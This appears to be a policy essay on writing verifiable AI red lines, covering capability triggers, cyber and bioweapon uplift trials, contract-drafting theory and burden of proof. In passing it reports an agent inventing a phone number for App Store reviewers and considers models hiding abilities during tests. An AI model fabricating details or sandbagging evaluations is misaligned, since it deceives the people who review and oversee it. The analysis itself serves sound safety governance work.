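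**Open-world tests.** Kapoor and Kirgis propose giving an agent a long, messy real-world task and studying closely what it does, as an alternative to benchmarks. Their project is called CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations). The 18 authors include the sceptics Kapoor and Narayanan and three researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models for dangerous capabilities, so the method has support beyond one camp.

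In the first CRUX test, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. This meant writing the software, signing it, publishing a privacy policy, filling in Apple's forms and getting through review. The agent succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, after it forgot where it had stored some credentials. It also invented a phone number for the reviewers. The test cost about $1,000. Development accounted for $25 of that, and nearly all the rest went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review.

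A benchmark of coding skill would have shown neither the success with Apple's forms nor the false phone number. But Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that open-world tests are hard to repeat, cannot reliably rank models, and depend on conditions that change, since an agent may later find a solution online. When people help an agent past an obstacle, it can also be unclear how much credit the agent deserves. One success shows that something is possible but not that it is reliable, and one failure shows very little. Open-world tests therefore suit a trigger that requires only one demonstration, provided the parties agree beforehand which kinds of human help would disqualify a demonstration.

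**AI's share of research.** Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. It based the estimate on ratings by its own models.

The share of work done by AI sounds closer to the feared capability than any benchmark, but it is not the same as a gain in speed. If AI did 26 percent of a job instantly and people took as long as before over the rest, the job would go only 1.35 times as fast. At 50 percent it would go twice as fast, at 80 percent five times, and at 90 percent ten times. A trigger at half the work could look premature to a sceptic, yet the company might reach a much larger acceleration within months of crossing it.

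Outsiders also struggle to check the figures. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. Anthropic gave METR unusual access for the assessment, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions. But it found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a sceptic who can't see that evidence has to trust METR's judgement.

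**Incidents.** Even when harm has already happened, people can dispute what it shows. In Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), published after the breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI's chief executive declined to rest the case for caution on that incident and pointed to the speed of progress. OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* cites the same incident while discussing risks that do not begin with malicious people. An agreement that refers only to "a serious incident" would leave the parties to argue afterwards about the damage, the cause and AI's part in it.

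### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that would avoid most of these practical difficulties. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous amount of text. When the model is then given a text it has not seen, it assigns a probability to every possible next token at each point. Its loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next, and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss.

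A lower loss is better. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.7, so on average the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. At a loss of 0.76, the perplexity is about 2.1.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki argues that modern AI gets its intelligence mainly from being trained to predict, and that developers' many other techniques mostly put that intelligence to use. If so, one number tracks the source of most other capabilities. Pachocki wants developers to compare their figures and use them in shared safety standards. These standards would set limits that developers would cross only once they could monitor AI well enough.

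OpenAI began by publishing its own figures. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99 on the company's internal code. Models began to solve open mathematical problems once the loss fell to about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

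Some people who worry about AI risk welcomed the disclosure. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) called perplexity a good candidate for one such measure and quoted a METR employee who thought it much better than computing power alone. Much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently, which lowers a model's loss but does not show up in a count of arithmetic operations.

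Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but found three drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) sets them out with Kaplan's figures.

The first is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which developers reward a model for good answers or completed tasks. The table shows four OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

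| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could shift the measured loss by changing how it arranges the training or formats the test. Outsiders would have trouble noticing because each company measures loss on its own private code. For the same reason, outsiders can compare how fast two companies' losses fall, but not the losses themselves. A neutral body could hold a common set of unseen text for testing, but it would have to keep that text out of every company's training data.

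The third objection is that developers who could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks "may be a more dangerous path". In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov roughly estimates how fast models could still improve under such a limit. Among reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52 percent as fast as it did at the frontier of such models (confidence interval 35 to 75 percent). If the same holds for the leading companies' closed models, which Ivanov doubts anyone can assume, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress.

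The two companies disagree less than this suggests. Pachocki proposed limits based on loss "and other measurements", as Kaplan acknowledges, and Kaplan wants to combine measures of general capability, a model's ability to evade monitoring, and how far AI speeds up AI research. Kaplan mainly objects that the trigger could miss dangerous models, which should trouble the concerned party most. A sceptic would object that predicting code well harms nobody. Perplexity could give both sides an early reason to test a model more carefully, but neither should accept it as the only trigger.

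### Turning test results into expected harm

If concrete measures stop tracking the feared risk, estimating how much harm each test result implies might link them to it again. Anterola and colleagues tried this in July 2026 for cyberattacks, where the three main developers used different kinds of thresholds.

Google DeepMind's threshold depended on the outcome. A model crossed it by helping with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale". OpenAI's two thresholds depended on what the model could do, such as automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. Anthropic had no cyber threshold. An earlier version of its policy had put off deciding on one, and the February 2026 version dropped the category.

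The difference mattered that April. GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network in two of ten attempts, and OpenAI applied the safeguards its policy required. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the same attack in six of ten, but no cyber rule in Anthropic's policy took effect.

To put the thresholds on one scale, Anterola and colleagues estimate the annual harm from each type of attack:

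expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

The estimate for password theft by phishing starts with 80 million attempts a year. It assumes that AI adds another 20 percent, that 12 percent of the added attempts succeed, and that each success costs $10,000, which comes to $19.2 billion. The same calculation is repeated for ten types of attack, and the total is adjusted for how the developer releases the model. If anyone could use a model like Mythos Preview through a public service, the total would be $67.9 billion a year. If only vetted customers could, it would be about $0.3 billion. The threshold used for comparison is $1 billion, the property damage at which California's Senate Bill 53 counts an incident as catastrophic, although the law refers to a single incident and the total covers a year.

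A sceptic has good reason to reject this translation, because the total barely depends on the test:

| Simulated attacks completed | Estimated added harm a year |
|---|---|
| None in ten | $49.9 billion |
| Two in ten (GPT-5.5) | $55.9 billion |
| Six in ten (Mythos Preview) | $67.9 billion |

A model that never completes the attack is already about fifty times over the $1 billion mark. Nearly three-quarters of the Mythos Preview total comes from phishing, email fraud and other mass-market crime, and the estimates for those crimes do not use the test result. The calculation also leaves out AI's value to defenders.

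The sceptic can even get below $1 billion using alternatives that Anterola and colleagues discuss. If defensive AI cancels out the added mass-market crime, $18.25 billion remains. Nearly all of that assumes that attackers would succeed 60 percent of the time, as Mythos Preview did in the simulation. Multiplying the chances of success at each stage of a similar attack gives only 8.4 percent, which lowers the total to about $2.8 billion. The estimates also assume that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, but the plausible range starts at $100 billion. Every figure scales with that one, so using $100 billion lowers the total to about $0.55 billion.

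A concerned party could raise the total just as easily by assuming that AI working at machine speed would launch many times more attacks. So each side gets roughly the answer its existing beliefs imply. The translation is still useful for identifying what to measure next, such as how often vetting lets a criminal through. Biology is harder still because almost nobody has attempted a sophisticated biological attack, and Anterola and colleagues conclude that they cannot yet set a numerical threshold for such attacks.

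The proposal describes its cyber inputs as illustrative, and its trigger does not depend on them. The trigger fires when a model completes the whole simulated attack at least some of the time with a fixed budget of 100 million tokens. Both sides can see whether that has happened. The rule has to include the budget because models do better with more tokens, and the improvement showed no sign of levelling off.

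The rule requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, to prevent one lucky run from triggering the red line. As written, this precaution has no effect, because a single completion always puts the lower end of the chosen type of interval above zero. A sceptic could reasonably ask for a lower end above 5 percent, which would take three completions in ten runs at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Mythos Preview would have met that requirement, but GPT-5.5 would not.

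For AI that automates AI research, Anterola and colleagues measure the speed of progress instead of harm. OpenAI's threshold is progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months, and Anthropic's, in the April 2026 version of its policy, was twice the normal rate over a year. If "several months" means three, both thresholds require a year's more progress than the baseline rate would produce in the same period. Anterola and colleagues propose a common trigger: benchmark scores rising at least five times as fast as a fixed earlier trend for at least three months.

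Mythos Preview did not meet it. The model scored 161 on Anthropic's capability index, 16 points above a predecessor released 134 days earlier. That is about 44 points a year, or 2.7 times the earlier trend of 16. The doubling that METR estimated in November would also fall well short. Someone who expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 could reasonably fear that one will arrive before the trigger fires. A sceptic may object that scores could rise quickly because a company bought more chips, even if AI contributed little.

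### Using a cheap measure to call for a hard test

The parties can use more than one measure. Crossing a threshold on an early measure that is easy to run, such as perplexity or a benchmark, could oblige the developer to run a limit eval, and only the result of that eval would trigger the mitigation. A false alarm from the early measure would then mean extra testing, which a sceptic can accept much more easily than a halted release.

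The earlier example of when each side should sign shows how much this could help. Suppose the hard test misses 10 percent of dangerous models and gives false alarms for 10 percent of harmless ones. Used alone, it would leave the sceptic 0.05 units worse off than having no rule. Adding a cheap first test that misses only 5 percent of dangerous models but fires on half the harmless ones would cut false alarms to 5 percent and raise misses to 14.5 percent, if the two tests' errors are independent. The sceptic would then be 0.38 units better off than with no rule, before counting the cost of the tests, and would have a reason to sign.

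The extra misses reduce the concerned party's gain from about 48 units to 46. The two tests' errors may also be correlated, since a model that hides its abilities in one test may hide them in the other. The concerned party could therefore ask that the agreement list incidents that would also require the hard test, even if the model had scored too low on the cheap one to trigger it.

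## Wording the line: what precision and vagueness each cost

Once the parties know what to measure, they can write the red line as a rule or a standard. A rule fixes in advance exactly what counts, such as "three completed attacks in ten attempts". A standard, such as "able to do serious damage to a defended network", leaves someone to judge afterwards whether a model meets it.

### Paying now or paying later

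Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, an economic analysis of legal commands, starts from the premise that rules usually take more effort to write and standards take more effort to use. Under a standard, people must guess how it applies to what they plan to do, and an adjudicator must interpret it after they have acted. If people can easily find out what a rule requires, they are more likely to behave as its drafters intended. This matters for a red line because a developer planning a training run needs to know beforehand which results would oblige it to stop.

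*Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design* (Scott and Triantis, 2006) applies the same reasoning to private contracts. If a contract calls for a widget weighing ten pounds, a court only has to decide whose measurement to accept. If it calls for a widget of "merchantable quality", the court must first decide what would show such quality before looking at the evidence. The parties can write a precise term, choosing a proxy at signing based on what they know about their business, or write a vague one and leave the choice to a court, which has hindsight. Scott and Triantis expect precise terms where a proxy will stay accurate whatever happens, and vague terms where the best proxy depends on how events turn out. AI capabilities often belong in the second group, because a test that is informative at signing may be too easy a year later.

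The parties always pay for precise drafting, but they pay for a dispute only if one arises. Suppose that designing a precise test costs $2 million, and that arguing over a vague clause would cost $20 million but would happen only if the capability appeared. The vague clause has the lower expected cost if the capability has less than a 10 percent chance of appearing. In the earlier example, the sceptic put that chance at 5 percent and the concerned party at 60 percent. The sceptic therefore expects the vague clause to cost $1 million, while the concerned party expects it to cost $12 million, so they disagree about whether the precise test is worth paying for.

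The sceptic's calculation changes if the clause covers many models. If each of ten models has a 5 percent chance of leading to a dispute, the expected cost of disputes is $10 million, and even the sceptic should pay for the precise test.

These calculations assume that the parties want the contract with the lowest combined cost. Thomas, in *Rational Contract Design* (2023), objects that this theory ignores how negotiations usually work and that practising lawyers have barely heard of it. Each side negotiating a red line will also choose wording that may give it an advantage later. A developer that expects to interpret the clause itself has a reason to prefer vague wording.

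### When a vague term makes sense

The buyer of a company can usually withdraw before the deal closes if the company has suffered a "material adverse change". This term is famously vague, and the parties could easily replace it with numbers. Choi and Triantis (2010) point out in *Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design* that commentators have called for numerical thresholds at least since the economic shock of September 2001, but the typical clause still has none.

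They argue that the vagueness can be useful. Revenue and share prices are easy to verify but only loosely related to a company's real condition, so a numerical threshold would produce false alarms and misses. Under a vague clause, a seller whose buyer walks away must decide whether to pay for a lawsuit. A seller who knows the business is sound is more likely to win, and so has more reason to sue, than one who knows it isn't. The expense of suing therefore helps reveal what the seller knows.

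A developer likewise knows more about its model than outsiders do. If contesting a trigger meant paying for a long and thorough examination, a developer confident that its model was harmless would be more willing to pay than one with doubts. But Choi and Triantis find that the benefit of this screening depends on how the cost of litigation compares with the stakes. If a month's delay costs a developer $500 million, a $5 million hearing will deter hardly any challenges. The parties would have to make losing a challenge much more expensive, perhaps by requiring a deposit.

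Parties also leave terms open because they cannot agree on them. Ben-Shahar (2004), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, explains when this is likely to work, using a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann. Roughly, two rational people who start from the same beliefs and know each other's opinions cannot go on disagreeing, because each will treat the other's opinion as evidence. If they still disagree, either they started from different beliefs or they haven't shared what they know convincingly. Ben-Shahar thinks a failure to share information may be short-lived, so it is reasonable to leave a term open while the parties keep talking. If they started from different beliefs, there is little reason to expect agreement later.

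The participants in the eight-week forecasting project seem to have started with different beliefs. If they signed a red line for "dangerous" models and postponed defining the word, they would probably have the same argument later, with a finished model awaiting release. Two testing teams that disagree about how many attempts a model needs could resolve that more easily, with a few trial runs.

Courts may also refuse to enforce an agreement that leaves a term open. Ben-Shahar cites Scott's sample of cases on indefinite contracts, in which judges often refused. Ben-Shahar proposes letting either side enforce the contract, but only on the terms most favourable to the other. Suppose a landlord and tenant leave the rent open, and a reasonable rent would be between $3,000 and $5,000 a month. A tenant who sued to enforce the lease would have to pay $5,000, and a landlord who sued would receive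 only $3,000.

A red line could leave "novice" undefined and require each party to prove its case under the other's definition. If the concerned party wants the word to include science graduates and the developer wants it to mean only people with no scientific training, the concerned party could demand the mitigation only by showing that the model helps people with no training, and the developer could demand official clearance only by showing that it doesn't help even graduates. Many models would help graduates but not people with no training, so neither party could prove its case. Since the developer holds the model, it could release one of these unless the agreement required it to wait.

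### A call for red lines that named none

The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the United Nations in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed it, which shows how much support an open term can attract. The signatories include Kokotajlo of *AI 2027*, Pachocki of OpenAI, and Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims that AI is close to human intelligence. The economist Oliver Hart also signed. Scott and Triantis cite him for the view that parties avoid terms like "quality" because a court cannot verify them.

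The signatories urge governments to agree on clear and verifiable red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The text they signed does not specify any. The organisers list examples in a separate Q&A, such as a ban on AI that can replicate or "significantly" improve itself without human authorisation, but say the campaign does not endorse any particular line.

Critics replied online, "The central question is what are the lines!" They argued that without the lines, the call was little more than a request for good regulation. Most of the examples had no identifiable threshold, and models had arguably crossed one already. Critics also expected conflict later, when signatories discovered they had supported different things.

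Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who leads the French centre, answered that a specific red line in the text would have been "likely suicidal for the whole project". Even the core team was unsure of the wording, and Segerie thought some versions would do more harm than good. The exact words would have to come from a dedicated negotiation.

This is a good explanation of how the organisers gathered so many signatures. But it also means the critics are largely right, because if naming one line would have ended the project, the signatories had not agreed on any line.

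The organisers also left out the word "extinction", which Segerie says would have stopped most of the heads of state and organisations from signing. They wrote about losing "meaningful human control" instead, which policymakers found more concrete. Leaving out "extinction" does less damage, because people can abide by the same red line for different reasons. A government worried about terrorism and a researcher worried about extinction could both sign the novice-weapon line, provided they agree on what a model has to do to cross it.

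Negotiators often settle the easy issues first. Ben-Shahar describes how states negotiate treaties article by article, each expecting the others not to reopen settled articles. The Global Call could not create that expectation, because the red lines would need the consent of governments and its signatories are mostly individuals and campaign groups.

The organisers held six workshops in five countries over the next six months, and the same six subjects came up at each: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. Participants agreed on these topics but not on thresholds. The organisers had hoped that states would endorse some initial lines at a summit in India in February 2026, and that by the end of the year either a UN resolution or a group of ministers would open the way to treaty negotiations.

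In September 2026 the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, was still calling for agreed international red lines (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). Later that month President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). By early December there was no sign that governments would meet the Global Call's end-of-year deadline.

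The United States objects to international control of AI, and a more precise text would not remove that objection, so vague wording is probably not the main obstacle to an agreement. But if the United States changed its mind, diplomats would still have nearly all the drafting to do.

### Words that honest readers apply differently

Developers' policies name their lines, but many of those lines depend on words that reasonable people could interpret differently. The last two phrases in the table come from two of OpenAI's "Critical" thresholds, which Segerie offered as examples of lines that might already be usable. The readings are illustrations and do not come from the companies.

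| Phrase | Policy and subject | A reading that fires early | A reading that fires late |
|---|---|---|---|
| "significantly help" | Anthropic, chemical and biological weapons | The model saves an undergraduate several weeks | The undergraduate succeeds only because of the model |
| "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | OpenAI (2025), the same weapons | Better answers than a search engine gives | A finished agent that the person could not otherwise have made |
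| "substantially uplift" | Anthropic (2025), state weapons programmes | The programme finishes months sooner | The state builds a weapon that was beyond it |
| "entry-level, remote-only Researcher" | Anthropic (2025), AI research | The model does the tasks given to a new recruit | The model could hold the job for a year and learn from it |
| "many hardened real-world critical systems" | OpenAI (2025), cyberattacks | A dozen well-defended systems | Most of the systems that banks and power grids rely on |
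| "sustainably for several months" | OpenAI (2025), AI research at five times its 2024 pace | Three months | Nine months |

Some of these phrases are easy to make precise. For example, the parties could replace "several months" with "three months". "Significantly" is harder, because the parties need to decide what to compare the model with, what to count, and how large a difference matters.

A different problem with "entry-level" is that the job may change as AI improves. If a company gives its routine work to AI, it will stop hiring people for that work and expect more from its recruits. The threshold then rises as the models approach it. By April 2026, Anthropic had instead set its line for AI research at a doubling of the pace of progress, which avoids this problem but depends on the company's estimate of its own pace.

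A developer can honestly read a vague red line as not yet crossed, and a company with a model ready to sell will find that reading more natural than its critics do.

### Redrafting a clause in four steps

The following clause has much the same form as the weapons lines above:

> The developer must apply the safeguards if a model can meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon.

A red line can specify the actor by replacing "a novice" with "a science graduate with no laboratory training, working alone with $50,000 and six months". The budget and time come from Karnofsky's example. The sceptic gains more from this change, because a model that only helps trained microbiologists can no longer trigger the clause. The concerned party also gains, because the developer can't insist on testing people who have never studied science. However, the clause no longer covers cases where the model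 makes small groups, richer individuals or trained biologists more dangerous.

A red line could replace "make a biological weapon" with "complete a harmless laboratory project that independent biologists have judged equally difficult". Nobody can test the original task, so the new wording gives the concerned party a trigger that can fire before an attack, without having to prove that anyone would attempt one. The sceptic gains because good answers to biology questions are not enough to trigger the line, and a graduate has to finish the project. However, the clause now leaves out chemical weapons, which a developer's policy may treat together with biological ones. It also leaves out help with parts of an attack that the project doesn't include, such as buying controlled materials without attracting attention.

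A red line is more precise if it replaces "meaningfully help" with a specific comparison, such as "at least double the success rate of similar people using only the tools available in 2021". Both the multiple and the date matter. If 1 percent of people succeed without the model and 4 percent succeed with it, the success rate has quadrupled but risen by only three percentage points. When the starting rate is low, the party more concerned about the risk will usually prefer a multiple, and the sceptic will prefer a minimum rise in percentage points.

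The fixed date also favours the concerned party. Suppose the clause instead compared each model with the best one already available, and five models in a row each raised the success rate by half. No single model would double it, but together the five would multiply it by 7.6. A sceptic can fairly reply that a fixed date may force a developer to restrict a model that adds nothing to what people can already download. The clause no longer covers a model that raises the success rate by less than double, even if millions of people will use it.

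**Name the test conditions.** The last change says who runs the test, how many people take part, and what the model may use:

> An independent laboratory runs a trial before release. The developer must apply the safeguards if people using the model complete the matched project at least twice as often as people using only the tools available in 2021. Each group has 100 science graduates with no laboratory training, who each work alone with $50,000 and six months. The laboratory tests the model without its refusals and with the best tools the developer offers any customer. The best estimate of the ratio decides the result.

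The sceptic knows what will happen and when, and the concerned party is protected against half-hearted testing. The clause's final sentence prevents a dispute over which end of the plausible range should count. That range can be wide. If 15 people in one group and 5 in the other succeed, the estimated ratio is 3, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1.1 to 7.9. But the clause no longer covers abilities that appear only when someone gives the released model better tools, or that the model hides during the trial.

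The trial in the precise clause is also expensive and slow. It allows up to $10 million for the participants' projects, takes 100 person-years of work and lasts six months. Anthropic released two of the models discussed earlier only 134 days apart, so a harmless model may be out of date before anyone can use it if the developer must wait for the result. Without that wait, the trial can't prevent the release of a dangerous model.

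Precise lists can also leave out things that nobody meant to exclude. Scott and Triantis mention a 1938 Virginia case in which the court held that a list that included "any horse, mule, cattle, hog, sheep, or goat" did not cover turkeys. A red line that names one kind of project could fail in the same way if a model turns out to be dangerous in a different kind.

### Combining a purpose, numbers and a decider

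Lenders face a similar choice and use both precise and vague wording. As Scott and Triantis describe it, a loan agreement typically lists specific events that let the lender demand early repayment, such as a missed payment or a lapse in insurance. Many agreements also let the lender do so if it believes in good faith that the borrower may not repay. A borrower bound only by the list could do something risky that it doesn't mention, while a lender with only the general clause might use it as an excuse to call in the loan when interest rates rise. When a contract has both, a court can use the list to limit the general clause, and the general clause to understand the purpose of the list.

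A red line on the same pattern might read:

> **Purpose.** The safeguards exist to prevent a model from giving people without specialist training a realistic chance of making a biological weapon. **Indicators.** The panel will presume that a model needs the safeguards if it exceeds either score in the annex, and does not need them if it exceeds neither. Any party may present evidence against the presumption. **Decision.** A panel named in this agreement will rule within 30 days and give written reasons. It may also consider dangers that the indicators do not measure.

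The annex could contain two quick tests, a set of laboratory problems and a short practical exercise for amateurs. The sceptic gets a presumption that a low-scoring model can go ahead, so anyone who wants to stop it must produce evidence. The concerned party gets a way to address dangers the tests miss. The developer can also argue that a high score is misleading, for instance because the model saw the questions during training.

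The words "including, but not limited to" are worth keeping. Scott and Triantis describe a lease that let the landlord end it "for good cause" and then listed examples such as unpaid rent and property damage. An appeals court decided that keeping a dog was not good cause, because courts tend to confine a general phrase to things like the examples that follow it. An adjudicator could similarly read a purpose clause followed by two biology tests as covering only what those tests measure.

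Keeping the numbers in an annex lets the parties replace a test without renegotiating the purpose. Segerie similarly suggested that a technical body could turn a treaty's red lines into measurable thresholds and update them as the science changed. Segerie also argued that having a threshold matters more than its exact value, and compared it to the accepted probability of a catastrophe in aviation. That is reasonable for a score in the annex if neither side can change the score alone once a model's results are known.

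The parties should name the panel before they sign, because if no one has been appointed to interpret the purpose clause, they will be left to argue about its meaning during a dispute over the trigger. Ben-Shahar notes that handing a decision to a third party suits people who would accept a compromise but disagree about what is fair. It doesn't suit people who want to keep a veto. If either side insists on a veto over the panel's rulings, the parties would do better to sign the narrow rule and attach a list of the known dangers it leaves out.

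## Deciding when the tests cannot tell

However carefully the parties word a red line, some results will fall in a grey zone, where the evidence can show neither that the risk is low nor that it is high. Anthropic's models entered this zone for biological weapons in May 2025, and an agreement that covered only clear results would not have helped in deciding what to do.

### Safeguards without a finding

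That month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Its policy required these protections for any model that crossed the company's version of the novice-weapon line, which then also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed that line. But the model had clearly outperformed its predecessor on some proxy tasks, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from anything they had tried before. Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the line, so it applied the protections as a precaution.

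Anthropic used separate AI models to screen users' messages and Opus 4's replies and to block a narrow range of help with biological weapons. To protect the model's weights, it also restricted the flow of data out of its systems and required two people to authorise certain actions. The company said it might return to its earlier protections if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

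Anthropic could take this precaution quickly because it had prepared. After releasing the previous model, it decided to protect its next leading model this way whether or not tests showed a need. It had also noticed that the closer a model comes to a threshold, the longer it takes to work out which side the model is on.

Nine months later, Anthropic still didn't know. Karnofsky, who had joined the company and led the rewrite of its policy, said in February 2026 that despite significant effort there was no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He now thought it had been a mistake to imagine that companies would reach a single line early enough to prevent serious risk but late enough to persuade governments to act. A careful developer may lose confidence that its model is safe long before a sceptic agrees that it is dangerous.

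### What 153 novices could settle

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet.

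Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed all three core tasks. That supports the sceptic, but other results suggest that AI helped. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, including cell culture, where 69 percent succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the group without AI. More of them also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

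The trial was too small for such a difficult project. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, and a survey of experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 percent. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Participants' opinions were not a good substitute for the missing data. Over time, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst that a leading model could do.

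Suppose a red line applies when a model doubles novices' success rate. For the three core tasks, the trial's estimated ratio is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. That interval includes 2, so the red line applies if the developer has to rule out a doubling, but not if the concerned party has to prove one.

A much larger trial would help. If 6 percent of people succeed unaided and the model makes no difference, a trial needs roughly 500 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of ruling out a doubling of the success rate. The precise clause drafted earlier called for 100 people in each group and relied on the best estimate. At the same unaided success rate, it would give a false alarm for about 15 percent of models that provide no help and miss about 45 percent of models that exactly double the success rate.

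### The biology rulings of 2026

Anthropic now has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons: CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. In June 2026 it treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called the CB-2 ruling "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In July it ruled the same way on Claude Opus 5.

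The autumn models brought little more certainty. On 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 again placed the model between the two thresholds, with some uncertainty about the upper one. Later that month, the company treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1. In November it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, although its *Claude Mythos 5.2* acknowledges that people could misuse such advanced biology skills to create dangerous weapons. Mowshowitz agreed with the November judgment but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

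So in a year and a half the grey zone moved from the lower threshold to the upper one, where testing is harder because a company needs rare experts to judge whether a model could replace them. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, pointed to Anthropic's dependence on evaluations that need a lot of human work. The newest automated CB-2 test that MCNAIR knew of was more than three months old when Mythos 5.1 came out.

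The rulings also mattered less than one might expect. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that Anthropic added protections against both kinds of weapon with Mythos 5, although it judged that the model had crossed only the lower threshold. That is reassuring if the company is cautious, but the other party to an agreement could not have required it.

### Who has to prove what

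The parties to an agreement can deal with an unclear test result by assigning the burden of proof. An "act unless shown safe" rule requires the mitigation until the developer shows that the capability is absent, while an "act only if shown dangerous" rule requires it only once someone shows that the capability is present.

The two parties from the earlier arithmetic show how much this matters. The sceptic put the chance of the capability at 5 percent and the value of the mitigation at 30, while the concerned party put them at 60 percent and 100. The mitigation cost each of them 10. Suppose a clear test result is always right, but the tests give no clear result 60 percent of the time, whether or not the capability is present. As before, having no rule is worth zero.

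| What an unclear result requires | Concerned party | Sceptical party |
|---|---|---|
| The full mitigation ("act unless shown safe") | 51.6 | −4.7 |
| Nothing ("act only if shown dangerous") | 21.6 | 0.4 |
| An interim safeguard that costs 1 and prevents half the harm | 39.0 | 0.25 |

The sceptic would rather have no agreement than accept the first rule. They object that nobody can prove a model harmless, so the mitigation could last for ever. A developer might run a trial with a thousand people, get another unclear result, and have to start again with its next model.

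The concerned party gains something from the second rule, but less than half of what the first would provide. They object that the first conclusive evidence of a dangerous capability may be an attack. The second rule also rewards weak testing, because the developer runs the tests and benefits whenever they show nothing. "Act unless shown safe" gives the developer a reason to pay for better tests, since only clear evidence of safety will lift the mitigation.

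Both sides gain from the interim safeguard, although it is neither side's first choice. It works in this example because its burden is small relative to the harm it prevents. The sceptic would refuse it if that burden were more than about 1.4.

The parties could also choose different defaults for different decisions. A developer can withdraw a model it hosts, but it cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. A sceptic who rejects "act unless shown safe" as a rule for all releases might accept it for publishing weights if hosted models got "act only if shown dangerous" in exchange. The concerned party would still worry about whatever an attacker learned from a hosted model before the developer withdrew it.

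### The argument over evidence-based policy

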